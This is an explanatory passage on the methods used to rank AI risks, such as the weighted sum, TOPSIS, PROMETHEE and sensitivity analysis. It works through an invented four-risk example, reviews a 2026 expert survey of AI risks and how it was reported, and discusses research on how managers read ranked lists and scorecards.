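Mean severity treats the five levels as equally far apart. Moving one percentage point of probability from "negligible" to "minor" raises the mean as much as moving it from "severe" to "catastrophic", but the first move adds at most $10,000 to the expected loss and the second adds at least $900 million.

The two measures can therefore rank risks in opposite orders. Suppose an expert thinks voice-clone fraud (A) is equally likely to do substantial or severe harm worldwide over five years. The same expert gives AI help with a mass-casualty weapon (C) a 94 per cent chance of doing negligible harm and a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are invented, like the scores in the running example.

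| Option | Mean severity | Expected financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| A. Voice-clone fraud | 3.50 | At most $5.05 billion |
| C. Mass-casualty weapon | 1.24 | At least $6 billion |

A is far ahead of C on mean severity, but C has the larger expected loss wherever the actual losses fall within their bands. A's expected loss is at most $5.05 billion (half of $100 million plus half of $10 billion), while C's is at least $6 billion (6 per cent of $100 billion).

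The mean would be a reasonable measure for someone whose concern rose equally with each step up the scale. The levels would then work as a value function, like the finance director's curve for fraud losses. Nobody asked the experts whether they felt this way, and equal steps would imply that going from a few injuries to a few deaths is as bad as going from hundreds of thousands of deaths to several million.

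Expected loss also has a weakness, which is that it depends mostly on the top severity level. With the panel's figures for dangerous capabilities, catastrophe contributes at least $21.5 billion to the expected loss, and the four lower levels together contribute at most $7.9 billion. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the estimated probability and size of events that have never happened. Publishing the probability of catastrophe alongside the expected loss, as Saeri and colleagues did, is better than publishing only one of them.

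Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms described at each level of the scale may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares a level with one million deaths, might be closer to 100 million. Experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to picture or count. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, which falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". This gap arose when people testing the survey said that $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophe, since some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

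The categories also overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so C would count toward two of the top five entries. Splitting C's harm between them might lower both, while counting it in full under each would raise both.

The panel's probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts are not practised forecasters, that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than good forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, although one counted only events that kill at least 800 million people. There is no particular reason to expect the same bias for every risk, since experts on misaligned AI have hardly any past cases to learn from,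 unlike experts on fraud. Only a uniform bias would be sure to leave the ranking unchanged.

The study's headline finding is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe. This sorts the risks by a threshold instead of ranking them. The paper uses 10 per cent only as a reference level for describing the results, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the figure more weight, noting that most established risk management frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable and require action. That broad conclusion would hold even if the estimates were considerably too high, because even a 2 per cent probability would be alarming for an event of this size. The count of 18 is much less secure. It includes false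 information, for example, whose interval starts below the threshold, at 8.9 per cent.

### What the panel expected from mitigation

Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe fell more unevenly. The last column below is calculated from the published figures, some of which are rounded to whole percentages.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Proportional fall |
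|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These results can support at least three lists of priorities. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie for first by percentage points removed, as each fell by about 10 points. Competitive dynamics ranks first by proportional fall. If the committee cares about the risk that remains afterwards, dangerous capabilities, weapons and environmental harm tie for first at 12 per cent, although environmental harm was not initially among the five most severe risks.

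A funder cannot use any of these lists to decide which measure to pay for. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts on a figure such as a share of national income. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured export controls and another a voluntary code of conduct, and the survey would record both answers as estimates of the same effect.

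The size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because the survey cannot separate three possible reasons that Saeri and colleagues give for the larger reductions in the worst risks. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, they may know of work already under way, or the risks may have had further to fall. The survey also did not cover costs or side effects, and its designers suggest a separate Delphi study to rate individual mitigations on effectiveness and tractability.

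### Ranking specific measures

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) treats choosing security controls for machine-learning systems as a multi-criteria problem. It sets weights with a variant of the weighted sum, but lets users substitute another method, such as TOPSIS or AHP, and keep the rest of the framework. The substitution works in software because the methods accept the same table, but it may produce a different list of controls.

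Many papers now apply such methods to AI, often in "fuzzy" versions that replace each verbal answer with a low, a middle and a high number. For instance, *Evaluating AI-Driven Mental Health Solutions* (2025) ranks mental-health tools with two fuzzy methods, on criteria including cost-effectiveness, ethical compliance and clinical outcomes.

Akbar, Khan and colleagues (2025) give a fairly typical example in *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development*. They searched academic papers and other documents for things that encourage ethical AI development, and sorted the twenty "motivators" they found into eight groups, such as human resources, coordination and standards. Ten experts rated every motivator, and fuzzy TOPSIS turned the ratings into a ranking. Building diverse teams came first, with a closeness of 0.399, followed by setting up a governance body (0.378) and appointing a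 leader responsible for ethical AI (0.359).

The main problem with the ranking by Akbar and colleagues is its criteria. They used the eight groups of motivators as the columns of the decision table, but a group such as "coordination" is a category of actions, not a goal that an action could achieve. It is therefore unclear what an expert means by giving diverse teams a high rating on "technology factor". They treated human resources as a criterion to minimize, so a high rating there lowered a motivator's position, while high ratings in the other seven columns raised it. None of the columns measures how much an action would reduce harm.

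The ranked options also mix problems, such as "Erosion of privacy" and "AI collides with patent law", with actions, such as checking training data for bias. The conflict with patent law came sixth, ahead of the bias check.

The calculation by Akbar and colleagues also departs from their own formula. The formula adds up a motivator's distances from the worst point on the eight criteria, but the published table uses only the largest of the eight. Using the sum raises the closeness of diverse teams from 0.399 to 0.770. The top five motivators stay in the same order, and no other motivator moves by more than two places. Also dropping the human-resources column leaves the top five unchanged, but a roadmap for ethics and privacy rises from eleventh in the published list to sixth.

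The first five places are therefore quite robust to changes in the arithmetic, but this doesn't make the meaning of the columns any clearer. Fuzzy numbers don't clarify it either. They allow for vagueness in a phrase like "strongly more important", but a committee that chose the wrong criteria would still have to replace them.

### The running example under thirteen rules

The four AI risks are voice-clone fraud (A), an AI agent taking harmful unauthorised actions (B), AI help with a mass-casualty weapon (C) and a biased hiring system (D). Their scores are the same in every row below, so readers can see exactly what changes from one ranking to the next. For rules that use weights, the weights are 0.4 for likelihood, 0.4 for severity and 0.2 for irreversibility, or group weights that imply the same importance for each criterion.

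| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | C | A | B | D |
| AHP, each column rescaled to add up to 1 | C | A | B | D |
| Multiplicative utility, K = 5 | C | B | A | D |
| PROMETHEE II, any lead counts in full | C | B | D | A |
| PROMETHEE II, thresholds of 10 and 50 | C | A | B and D tie | |
| Maximum | C | A | D | B |
| Choquet integral, likelihood and severity redundant | C | A | D | B |
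| Geometric mean | B | D | A | C |
| Minimum | B | D | A | C |
| Choquet integral, likelihood and severity synergistic | B | D | A | C |
| VIKOR | B | C | D | A |
| Likelihood × severity | A | D | B | C |
| TOPSIS | A | D | C | B |

Three of the four risks come first under some rule and last under another. The fourth, D, never comes first. None of the thirteen would help a committee justify spending most of its budget on the hiring system.

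The row count, which C leads by seven to four to two, should not decide the winner because it depends on which methods the table includes. The table has two versions of PROMETHEE and two of the Choquet integral, and adding a dozen power means with low exponents would give B a majority.

### Changing the weights

A committee that has settled on the weighted sum still has to ask whether its result depends on weights that nobody can state very precisely. Sensitivity analysis tests this by changing the inputs and checking whether the ranking changes. The usual first step is to vary one weight and split the remainder among the others in their original proportions, so here severity keeps twice the weight of irreversibility.

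| Weight of likelihood | Order under the weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Below 0.250 | C, B, D, A |
| 0.250 to 0.368 | C, B, A, D |
| 0.368 to 0.455 | C, A, B, D |
| 0.455 to 0.500 | A, C, D, B |
| 0.500 to 0.520 | A, D, C, B |
| Above 0.520 | A, D, B, C |

The boundary between A and C can be found by writing each total as a function of the likelihood weight *w*. The other two criteria together give A 33.3 points and C 100, so the totals are

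A = 90*w* + 33.3(1 − *w*) and C = 10*w* + 100(1 − *w*).

A and C tie when *w* is 0.455, and at 0.46 A leads by 59.4 to 58.6. The committee's weight of 0.40 is not far below the tie, and C falls from first place to last as *w* rises from 0.455 to 0.52.

In the swing-weighting exercise, the committee gave likelihood and severity 100 points each and irreversibility 50. With these weights, C scored 8 points higher than A, but the two would have tied if the committee had given likelihood 125. Few people could justify choosing 100 over 125, so the committee should treat the order of A and C as unsettled.

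Scores need the same treatment. If C's other scores stayed the same, its severity could drop from 100 to 80, or its irreversibility from 100 to 60, before A caught up. If both dropped together, half of each change would be enough for a tie, at a severity of 90 and an irreversibility of 80. Testing scores one at a time can therefore make a ranking look more robust than it is, especially when the same mistake would affect two scores, as it would if the committee had overestimated how many people the weapon could kill.

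An analyst can also consider every possible set of weights. If all sets are equally likely, C comes first under the weighted sum in 71 per cent of them and A in 29 per cent. B and D never come first, as the averages of A and C already implied. These percentages depend on which weights the analyst allows. If the committee is sure only that irreversibility should not outweigh either of the other criteria, C's share falls to 54 per cent and A's rises to 46 per cent.

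As with the nanomaterials, the percentages apply only to the range the analyst allowed, so a committee that already favours one end of that range should narrow it before looking at the result.

### Five methods and four sets of weights

Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) varied both the method and the weights in a hypothetical case where a medical institution chooses among ten AI diagnostic tools that differ in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the tools with the weighted sum, AHP, TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE, using four sets of weights meant to reflect realistic circumstances, and then tested how the rankings responded to changes in the weights. Because the tools are simulated, there are no patient outcomes to check the rankings against, so the comparison can only show when the choice of method matters and how much.

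The same design works for the four AI risks. The table uses the committee's weights, equal weights, and two sets that each give 0.6 to one criterion and 0.2 to each of the others. PROMETHEE's thresholds are 10 and 50.

| Weights | Weighted sum | AHP | TOPSIS | VIKOR | PROMETHEE II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's | C, A, B, D | C, A, B, D | A, D, C, B | B, C, D, A | C, A, B = D |
| Equal | C, B, A, D | C, B, A, D | C, A, B, D | B, C, D, A | C, A, B, D |
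| Likelihood 0.6 | A, D, B, C | A, D, B, C | A, D, B, C | A, D, B, C | A, D, B, C |
| Severity 0.6 | C, B, D, A | C, B, D, A | C, B, A, D | C, B, D, A | C, B, A, D |

With a weight of 0.6 on likelihood, all five methods rank the risks in the same order. With 0.6 on severity, they agree on the first two places. The choice of method matters most when the weights are balanced. Under the committee's own weights, three different risks come first, depending on the method. A committee that considers one criterion much more important than the others can therefore worry less about which method it uses.

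Changing the weights also moves C further than changing the method does. Under the weighted sum alone, C goes from first to last as the weights change, while none of the five methods places it lower than third under the committee's weights. Adding a geometric mean to the set would change this comparison, because it puts C last with those same weights. All five methods let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another to some degree, and none of them multiplies scores.

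Comparisons may use this set so often because the methods are popular. Danielson's comparison ranked TOPSIS, PROMETHEE and VIKOR next after AHP in prominence. Agreement among the best-known methods is weaker evidence than agreement among methods chosen because their assumptions differ.

Scale is another limit. *HugSelect* (2026), which presents a tool for choosing AI models from large online repositories, objects that studies like Olabanjo and Honenberger's usually assess a small, fixed set of options on criteria that experts set in advance. Someone choosing from such a repository would first have to extract the criteria and the evidence from incomplete descriptions and user discussions. A register of AI risks has a milder version of this problem, because new risks keep emerging and the information about them is patchy.

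### Whether disagreement between methods is a fault

When methods disagree, choosing the best one is itself a choice among options on several criteria, so it seems to require a method. Researchers have called this the decision-making paradox since 1989, when a study used four methods (the weighted sum, a weighted product and two versions of AHP) to choose the best of the four. Each method ranked one of the others first, and using that one instead put yet another first.

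The paradox is less damaging than it sounds. The 1989 study tested whether each method agreed with the weighted sum on problems where everything is in the same unit, and whether its top choice stayed the same when someone replaced a losing option with a worse one. Both are sensible tests, but neither measures whether a method fits what a particular decision-maker cares about. A committee only needs a method whose assumptions it accepts, and it can examine those assumptions directly without knowing which method is best in general.

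Another response is to run several methods and combine the rankings. In a Borda count, each method gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. With the committee's weights, the five methods in the table above give C 12 points, A 9, B 5.5 and D 3.5. Adding the geometric mean, the minimum and the synergistic Choquet integral changes the totals to 14.5 for B, 12 each for A and C, and 9.5 for D, so the winner depends on which methods the analyst includes. The Borda count also counts near-duplicate methods twice, which is the splitting bias again with methods in place of criteria. The weighted sum and AHP, for example, agreed in every row of the table.

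A more useful approach is to turn each disagreement into a question and see whether the committee can answer it.

| Source of disagreement | What the committee would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum or geometric mean | Can extreme severity make up for a very low likelihood? |
| Minimum or maximum | Should one reassuring feature be enough to lower a risk, or one alarming feature be enough to raise it? |
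| PROMETHEE's thresholds | Does a lead of 80 points matter any more than a lead of 50? |
| Likelihood × severity | Is a severity score of 100 two and a half times as bad as a score of 40? |
| Normalisation in TOPSIS | Should a point of likelihood count for 44 per cent more once fraud leaves the table? |

The first three questions are about values, so two thoughtful people could answer them differently, and the methods should then produce different rankings. The fourth is about what the scores mean, which nobody knows for the committee's scale. The last hardly makes sense as a preference, so a ranking that depends on it is partly an accident of the arithmetic.

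Some of the disagreement is about facts, so discussing values can't settle it. Better evidence about how much AI models help weapon-makers would help settle C's likelihood score, and with it C's rank under the geometric mean.

Answering these questions rules out the plain product of likelihood and severity, as well as TOPSIS as usually calculated. TOPSIS with fixed scales would still put A first, but the committee can also reject it for discounting risks that are extreme on two criteria at once. Every remaining rule in the table of thirteen puts B or C first. If the committee keeps its weights, A can then rank first only if the scores contain a mistake. The choice between B and C depends mostly on the first question, which the committee can settle by asking the same trade-off question that separated the sum from the geometric mean.

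## What managers read into a ranked list

Most people who act on a ranking had no part in making it. A director may get a one-page list with C at the top and D at the bottom, perhaps with totals beside the names, and never see the value functions, the swing-weighting answers or the reasons for choosing one rule over another. Such a list is easy to misread in several ways.

### Ranks, gaps and ratios

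A ranked list doesn't show the gaps between totals, which are usually uneven. Under the weighted sum, the mass-casualty weapon (C) scores 64, voice-clone fraud (A) 56, unauthorised actions by an AI agent (B) 54 and the biased hiring system (D) 52. Second place is 8 points behind first, while third is only 2 points behind second. *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009), a review of the psychology behind such judgements, gives an example of choosing a flat in London. The five flats total 65, 56, 55, 54 and 38, so moving down one place lowers the total by 9 points at the top, 1 in the middle and 16 at the bottom.

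The three flats in the middle are also too close for their order to mean much. The published weights are 0.38 for cost and 0.32 for closeness to work. Moving 0.01 from closeness to cost puts the flat with 55 points ahead of the flat with 56. Nobody can state a weight that precisely, so a buyer who rejected a flat because it ranked third instead of second would be relying on noise.

Total scores can also mislead. Suppose two risks score 60 and 30, and a manager splits $90,000 in proportion to the scores, giving $60,000 to the first and $30,000 to the second. The committee then decides that the mildest harm on its scale should score 20 instead of 0, and keeps the top of the scale at 100. The scores become 68 and 44, and a proportional split now gives the risks about $54,600 and $35,400, although neither risk has changed. The ratio between two scores depends on where the committee puts the zero,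 which is arbitrary, but comparisons of the gaps between scores do not.

Ratios of scores don't match ratios of harm either. On the finance director's curve for fraud losses, a $1 million loss scores 25 and a $3 million loss scores 50, so twice the score stands for three times the money.

### Weights and importance

Irreversibility decides which risk comes first in the running example, even though it has the smallest weight, 0.2, half that of likelihood or severity. C scores 80 points more than A on irreversibility, which is worth 16 points in the total, and C finishes 8 points ahead. A manager might conclude from the low weight that irreversibility hardly matters and ignore it, but A would then lead C by 52 to 44.

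A criterion's effect on a ranking depends on both its weight and how much the options' scores differ on it. If every risk scores between 48 and 52 on a criterion with a weight of 0.5, that criterion can separate two risks by at most 2 points. A criterion with a weight of 0.1 can separate them by up to 10 points if the scores run from 0 to 100.

The same confusion can affect the weights. Morton and Fasolo report that people largely ignore the range of outcomes when an analyst asks them directly how important each criterion is, and that swing and trade-off questions only partly correct this. Some analysts believe that direct answers would match swing weights if the scales ran between levels that people naturally see as "neutral" and "good". Morton and Fasolo knew of no direct test of this belief.

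Weights also depend on how the analyst asks for them. In *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, Ishizaka and Siraj (2018) had people at a British university each use one of three methods to judge five campus coffee shops. Location got an average weight of 39 per cent from people who used MACBETH, which is based on verbal comparisons of differences, compared with 19 per cent from those who used AHP and 20 per cent from those who gave direct ratings. The three groups had similar backgrounds, and the shops' average scores did not differ significantly between methods, so the weights don't show that the MACBETH group cared twice as much about location.

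### The worst risk and the best place to spend

Suppose one risk has an expected loss of 100 and another has an expected loss of 40. The best available measure against the first risk cuts its loss by 5 per cent, and a measure against the second that costs the same cuts its loss by 50 per cent. The first measure prevents a loss of 5 and the second prevents a loss of 20, so a manager who can afford only one should choose the second, even though it addresses the smaller risk. To be equally good value, the first measure would have to cut the larger risk's loss by 20 per cent or cost a quarter as much.

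Dividing the money in proportion to the risks doesn't solve the problem. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. In this example, 71 per cent of the money would go to the larger risk. If funding a fraction of a measure achieves the same fraction of its effect, a budget equal to the price of one measure would prevent a loss of 9.3, less than half of what the same budget could prevent.

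A spending order is not a complete plan either, because the larger risk would still have an expected loss of 100 after the manager bought the better measure. A low return on safeguards can be a reason to stop the activity that creates the risk. Saeri and colleagues, who ranked risks by perceived danger alone, suggest that a catastrophic risk nobody can effectively reduce might call for another kind of response, such as restricting deployment or helping society adapt.

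Another organisation may also be better placed than the manager's own to address a risk on the list. For nearly all of the 24 AI risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3.

### Improving one score under a nonlinear rule

In the weighted sum, lowering any risk's severity score by 20 points reduces that risk's total by 8 points. Under the geometric mean, a manager can't work out the effect from the weights alone.

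| Effect of cutting severity by 20 points | A. Voice-clone fraud | C. Mass-casualty weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the weighted sum | 8 | 8 |
| Fall in the geometric mean | 11.7 | 3.4 |

Part of the reason is that the cut halves A's severity, from 40 to 20, but reduces C's by only a fifth, from 100 to 80. The drop in the geometric mean also depends on the other scores. If C's likelihood were 40 instead of 10, the same cut in severity would lower its geometric mean by 5.9 instead of 3.4.

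The effects of separate improvements also can no longer be added together. Suppose a call-back rule halves A's likelihood to 45, and a limit on transfer size halves its severity to 20. Either measure alone lowers A's geometric mean from 48.2 to 36.5, a fall of 11.7. Together they lower it to 27.7, a fall of 20.5 instead of 23.3. If two teams each claim credit for 11.7 points, they claim more than the company gained. In the weighted sum, the call-back rule lowers A's score by 18 points and the transfer limit lowers it by 8, whether or not the company adopts the other measure.

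### Coffee shops and computer advice

Ishizaka and Siraj tested whether the methods help the people who use them. About four-fifths of their 146 participants were undergraduates, and only a few were university staff. Each participant ranked the five coffee shops unaided, scored them on six criteria with one of the methods, saw the software's ranking and then ranked the shops again.

The reward was a £10 voucher. A coin toss decided whether the voucher would follow the person's first ranking or the software's, and only three randomly chosen shops were available, so the lower ranks mattered too. Anyone who preferred another shop could offer up to £1 to swap.

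The table shows what happened to the 145 people who finished.

| Method | Final ranking nearer the software's | Unclear | Final ranking nearer the first one | All three rankings the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHP | 24 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| MACBETH | 20 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Direct ratings | 28 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

Ishizaka and Siraj counted the first two columns as cases where the method helped, which gives 92 successes and 38 failures. The unclear cases include people whose final ranking was equally close to both earlier ones. Excluding all the unclear cases leaves a clear majority of 72 to 38, but only the direct ratings would be significant on their own at the usual 5 per cent level.

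A bigger problem is that people can move towards the software's ranking without making a better decision. Some may follow any advice from a computer. Ishizaka and Siraj propose testing this with placebo software that produces random rankings, and asking people how satisfied they were after they had spent the voucher.

Two of the results are consistent with people deferring to the computer. Of the 45 AHP users who reported a consistency ratio, only 8 met the usual limit of 0.10, yet the software seemed to help people with inconsistent answers about as often as the others. Ishizaka and Siraj conclude that the limit could be relaxed. Another explanation is that people accept a ranking without considering the quality of the answers it is based on. Among the 45 MACBETH users, 22 disagreed that the software was easy to use and 18 agreed, but 31 agreed with its ranking.

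Only 9 of the 93 people who could have swapped their voucher asked to. This is weak evidence that they liked the advice, because the difference between two campus coffee shops may not be worth even a small fee.

### Scorecards and summary scores

Managers have more experience with the balanced scorecard, a table of financial and other measures for judging a company's divisions. Some measures, such as net profit, are common to all divisions, while others are unique to one, such as customer satisfaction for a sales division.

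Taylor (2004) summarises an experiment by Lipe and Salterio in which 58 MBA students evaluated two divisions of a clothing company. The researchers varied how well the divisions did on measures common to both and on measures unique to each. The students gave better evaluations when results on the common measures were good, but good results on the unique measures had no similar effect. The students may have found the common measures easier to compare, although the company had chosen the unique ones to reflect each division's strategy. At least one later experiment found that people used both kinds.

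Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, confirmed the preference for common measures when evaluators lacked detailed information about how the measures were linked to each division's strategy. When evaluators received this information, they relied more on the linked measures than on the common ones.

In an experiment reported in *Interpreting the balanced scorecard* (Rich, 2007), experienced managers applied their own unequal weights when given none, and were unlikely to use all the measures. Their decisions did not always depend on the factors they had called important at the start. Even experienced managers would therefore probably not read a table of AI risks neutrally if it had no weights or total. They might concentrate on an easily compared column, such as money lost, and neglect evidence that exists for only one risk, such as tests of whether AI models help weapon-makers.

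In an experiment by Long, Mertins and Vansant (2015), described in the Journal of Accountancy, MBA students with corporate experience evaluated performance at a fictional retail store. The researchers' work suggests that stated weights can make evaluators less likely to consider relevant information from outside the scorecard, such as events beyond an employee's control. Publishing the weights in a risk table might similarly lead readers to overlook whatever the committee left out.

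A single summary score can affect judgements beyond the decision it was meant for. Data envelopment analysis calculates an efficiency score for each branch or department by comparing its results with those of the best performers. Ahn and Vazquez Novoa (2015), in *Effects of Data Envelopment Analysis on Performance Assessment*, found that these scores strongly influenced which units people chose to reward for non-financial performance. The outcome of that evaluation then acted as an anchor when the same people assessed financial performance, pulling their later judgements towards it.

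The participants were probably students, since *Data Envelopment Analysis* (Vazquez Novoa, 2017), a thesis that covers these experiments, has an appendix on students as surrogates for managers. But *Behavioral Public HR* (Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli, 2020) tested professionals, the nursing staff of a local health authority, and found that their assessments of subordinates were severely biased by anchors and by halo effects, in which an impression of one quality spreads to others. If the same happens with risks, a committee that has seen C in first place may give it higher scores on the next criterion. It would be safer to collect all the scores before showing anyone a total.

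Summary scores can also reduce a bias. *The decoy effect in relative performance evaluation* (Ahn and Vazquez Novoa, 2016) reports that adding a dominated unit made certain units that dominated it more attractive, which is a human version of rank reversal. Showing people which units were efficient reduced the effect. An overall score may therefore help readers ignore an irrelevant option, even though it can distract them from the separate criteria.

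### Why decision-makers reject an analysis

Many organisations know about these methods but do not use them. Ishizaka and Siraj cite a survey of IT companies in which 72 per cent had heard of multi-criteria methods and 33 per cent used them. For traditional methods such as cost-benefit analysis, the figures were 90 and 75 per cent.

Morton and Fasolo think part of the reason is emotional. In answering the analyst's hard questions, people can discover that their judgements are less coherent than they believed. This can be distressing, and some respond by rejecting the analysis. In public controversies, many of those affected also distrust formal models as technocratic and alienating. They prefer unaided judgement, although Morton and Fasolo see nothing in the psychological literature to support trusting it when the information is complex.

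Decision-makers also reject results that look wrong. Morton and Fasolo describe capital projects ranked by benefit per pound, which is usually a sensible spending order. Managers often complain that the list favours small projects. The scores may be wrong, because people's sense of value does not grow in proportion to the size of a benefit. In surveys, for example, people offer to pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl.

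Suppose a company can test 10 of its AI systems for $10,000 or 100 of them for $100,000. A committee gives the small programme a benefit of 30 and the large one 60, because the large one feels about twice as good. The small programme then ranks first, with 3 points of benefit per $1,000 compared with 0.6 for the large one. If every system matters equally, the large programme's benefit should have been 300, which would make the two equally good value. A manager who refuses to put the small programme first has therefore found a mistake in the committee's scores.

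Morton and Fasolo saw this pattern in project scores from the research division of a large technology company. Value per pound fell as projects became more expensive, and the fall was clearer for "strategic fit" than for financial returns, which are easier to calculate. Large projects could really be less efficient, so the pattern alone doesn't prove a bias, but it gives the analyst a reason to recheck the scores before assuming the manager is being irrational.

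### How business leaders heard about the AI ranking

The 2026 ranking of 24 AI risks reached business leaders in a much shorter form than the original paper. The business school MIT Sloan issued a press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), and published Burnham's article for managers, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

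The press release and the paper's table both list the five risks with the highest expected severity but omit their mean scores, which are almost equal. The press release puts weapons and cyberattacks second and competitive dynamics third, while the table reverses them. Neither order is wrong, because the two risks are tied, but readers can't tell that from either list.

Stopping at five also leaves out a risk that many readers would want to see, AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The list ranks risks by mean severity, so it includes false information, which had a 12.8 per cent probability of catastrophe without new mitigations, but omits misalignment, which had about 17 per cent.

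The headline calls the risks "urgent", but the experts rated how severe the harm might be over five years, not how soon anyone needed to act. Burnham also lists a second group of five risks that still had at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe after cost-effective mitigation. In this group, environmental harm and inequality replace competitive dynamics and false information. A manager could reasonably be unsure which five to discuss at the next board meeting.

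MIT Sloan also warns readers against combining the probabilities into one figure. The five in the second group are 12, 12, 12, 11 and 11 per cent, which add up to 58 per cent. The probability of at least one catastrophe would be 46 per cent if the risks were independent, but it could be as low as 12 per cent if the experts had the same few disasters in mind each time. The survey had no question about this joint probability.

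Low rankings also need careful interpretation. The experts rated harm to AI systems low, but the severity scale had no category for such harm, and some experts said the question was hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their charts and warned against reading the rating as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

Burnham's article does well to quote Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, saying that the listed harms are not certain to happen, and to describe how exposure differs between the information, national security and finance sectors. It also helpfully explains that competitive dynamics make other risks worse, which a plain list of five would obscure. Its advice to executives is sensible but general, and doesn't depend on which risk came first. For instance, it suggests they ask whether competition is making them deploy AI faster than they can update their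 governance.

The researchers next plan to check whether companies' responses are proportionate to the experts' concern. This could reveal risks that everyone has neglected. But companies should not set budgets in proportion to that concern, since a company might have good reasons to spend little on a serious risk that it can barely affect.

### Ways of presenting a result

Analysts have several alternatives to a plain ranked list, but none of the experiments above tested them on lists of risks, and Saeri and colleagues did not study how readers used their results. Researchers could test the formats directly by showing each group of managers the same risks in a different format, asking each group to divide a budget, and comparing the mistakes. For now, the case for each format rests mainly on logic and the scorecard studies.

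Tiers are the simplest alternative. In the running example, C could have the top tier to itself and A, B and D could share the next, because the only large gap is between C and A. Drawing the line at a round number such as 55 would instead group A with C, which scores 8 points higher, and separate A from B, which scores only 2 points lower. If the committee considers gaps of up to 3 points negligible, A is level with B and B is level with D, but A is not level with D, and no set of tiers can show all three relationships.

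Intervals show more of the uncertainty. In the next table, the weight of likelihood varies between 0.35 and 0.45, and severity always has twice the weight of irreversibility.

| Option | Total at 0.35 | Total at 0.45 | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 68.5 | 59.5 | 1 |
| A | 53.2 | 58.8 | 2–3 |
| B | 54.3 | 53.7 | 2–3 |
| D | 50.5 | 53.5 | 4 |

Readers can misinterpret intervals too. A beats D at every weight in the range, but their intervals overlap slightly because a higher weight on likelihood raises both totals. Readers who see the overlap might think that either could be ahead. Showing possible ranks alongside the intervals helps, though the ranks depend on the range of weights the analyst chose.

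A score profile shows each option's scores next to its total. In the flat example, Morton and Fasolo's two tables give the winning flat different scores for closeness to work, 0 in one and 70 in the other. With 0, its total would be 42 instead of 65, and it would fall from first place to fourth. A reader who saw only the totals could not have spotted the discrepancy. For AI risks, a profile would show at a glance which scores put C first.

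The scorecard experiments suggest that a profile is not enough by itself, since people may skip columns or rely mostly on the total. Banker and colleagues' result is the best evidence here for explaining why each column matters. In the running example, the profile could include a short note on why the committee scores irreversibility separately from severity.

Analysts can also state what would change the order, for example that C comes first unless the weight of likelihood exceeds 0.455 or C's severity falls below 80 with its other scores unchanged. A manager can then see which numbers to question and which disagreements to ignore. Anyone who dislikes the result can also see which number to try to change, so the analyst should record the evidence for that number before publishing the statement.

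For nonlinear rules, the analyst can divide the difference between two options among the criteria. Under the geometric mean, B leads C by 14.0 points. One way to divide this lead is to start from C's scores, change them one at a time to B's, and average the effect of each change over all six possible orders. Shapley importance uses the same averaging.

| Criterion | Contribution to B's lead over C |
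|---|---|
| Likelihood | +30.6 |
| Severity | −9.9 |
| Irreversibility | −6.7 |
| Total | +14.0 |

The table explains the lead well, but a manager could mistake its numbers for forecasts. If C's likelihood alone rose to B's level of 50, C's geometric mean would rise by 36.0 points, not 30.6. The division also depends on which risk C is compared with. If that were a hypothetical risk that scored 0 on everything, each criterion would get exactly a third of C's 39.8 points, whatever its weight, because the geometric mean stays at 0 until all three scores are above 0. C's low likelihood would then account for as much of the total as its extreme severity.

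The geometric mean also allows an explanation without any averaging. B's total is 1.35 times C's, because its higher likelihood multiplies the total by 1.90, its lower severity by 0.82 and its lower irreversibility by 0.87. These factors do not depend on the order of the changes, and if only C's likelihood rose to 50, its total would be multiplied by 1.90. The disadvantage is that managers would have to think in multiples, and most are used to adding points.

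## Whether the method should decide or only structure the decision

A committee that understands how a ranking was produced must still decide how much authority to give it. Under the weighted sum, AI help with a mass-casualty weapon (C) ranks first of the four risks. Some analysts would recommend treating C as the top priority because that follows from the committee's own scores and weights. Others would use the calculation to start a discussion, and some would rather report several rankings than one.

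### The case for a recommendation

Keeney and Raiffa call their approach prescriptive and offer it to normally intelligent people who want to think systematically about important problems and decide what to do. Keeney (1982), in *Decision Analysis*, describes the field as formalised common sense for decisions too complex to handle informally. The field rests on axioms, or basic rules about preferences. Under one of these, transitivity, someone who finds C more worrying than A, and A more worrying than D, should also find C more worrying than D.

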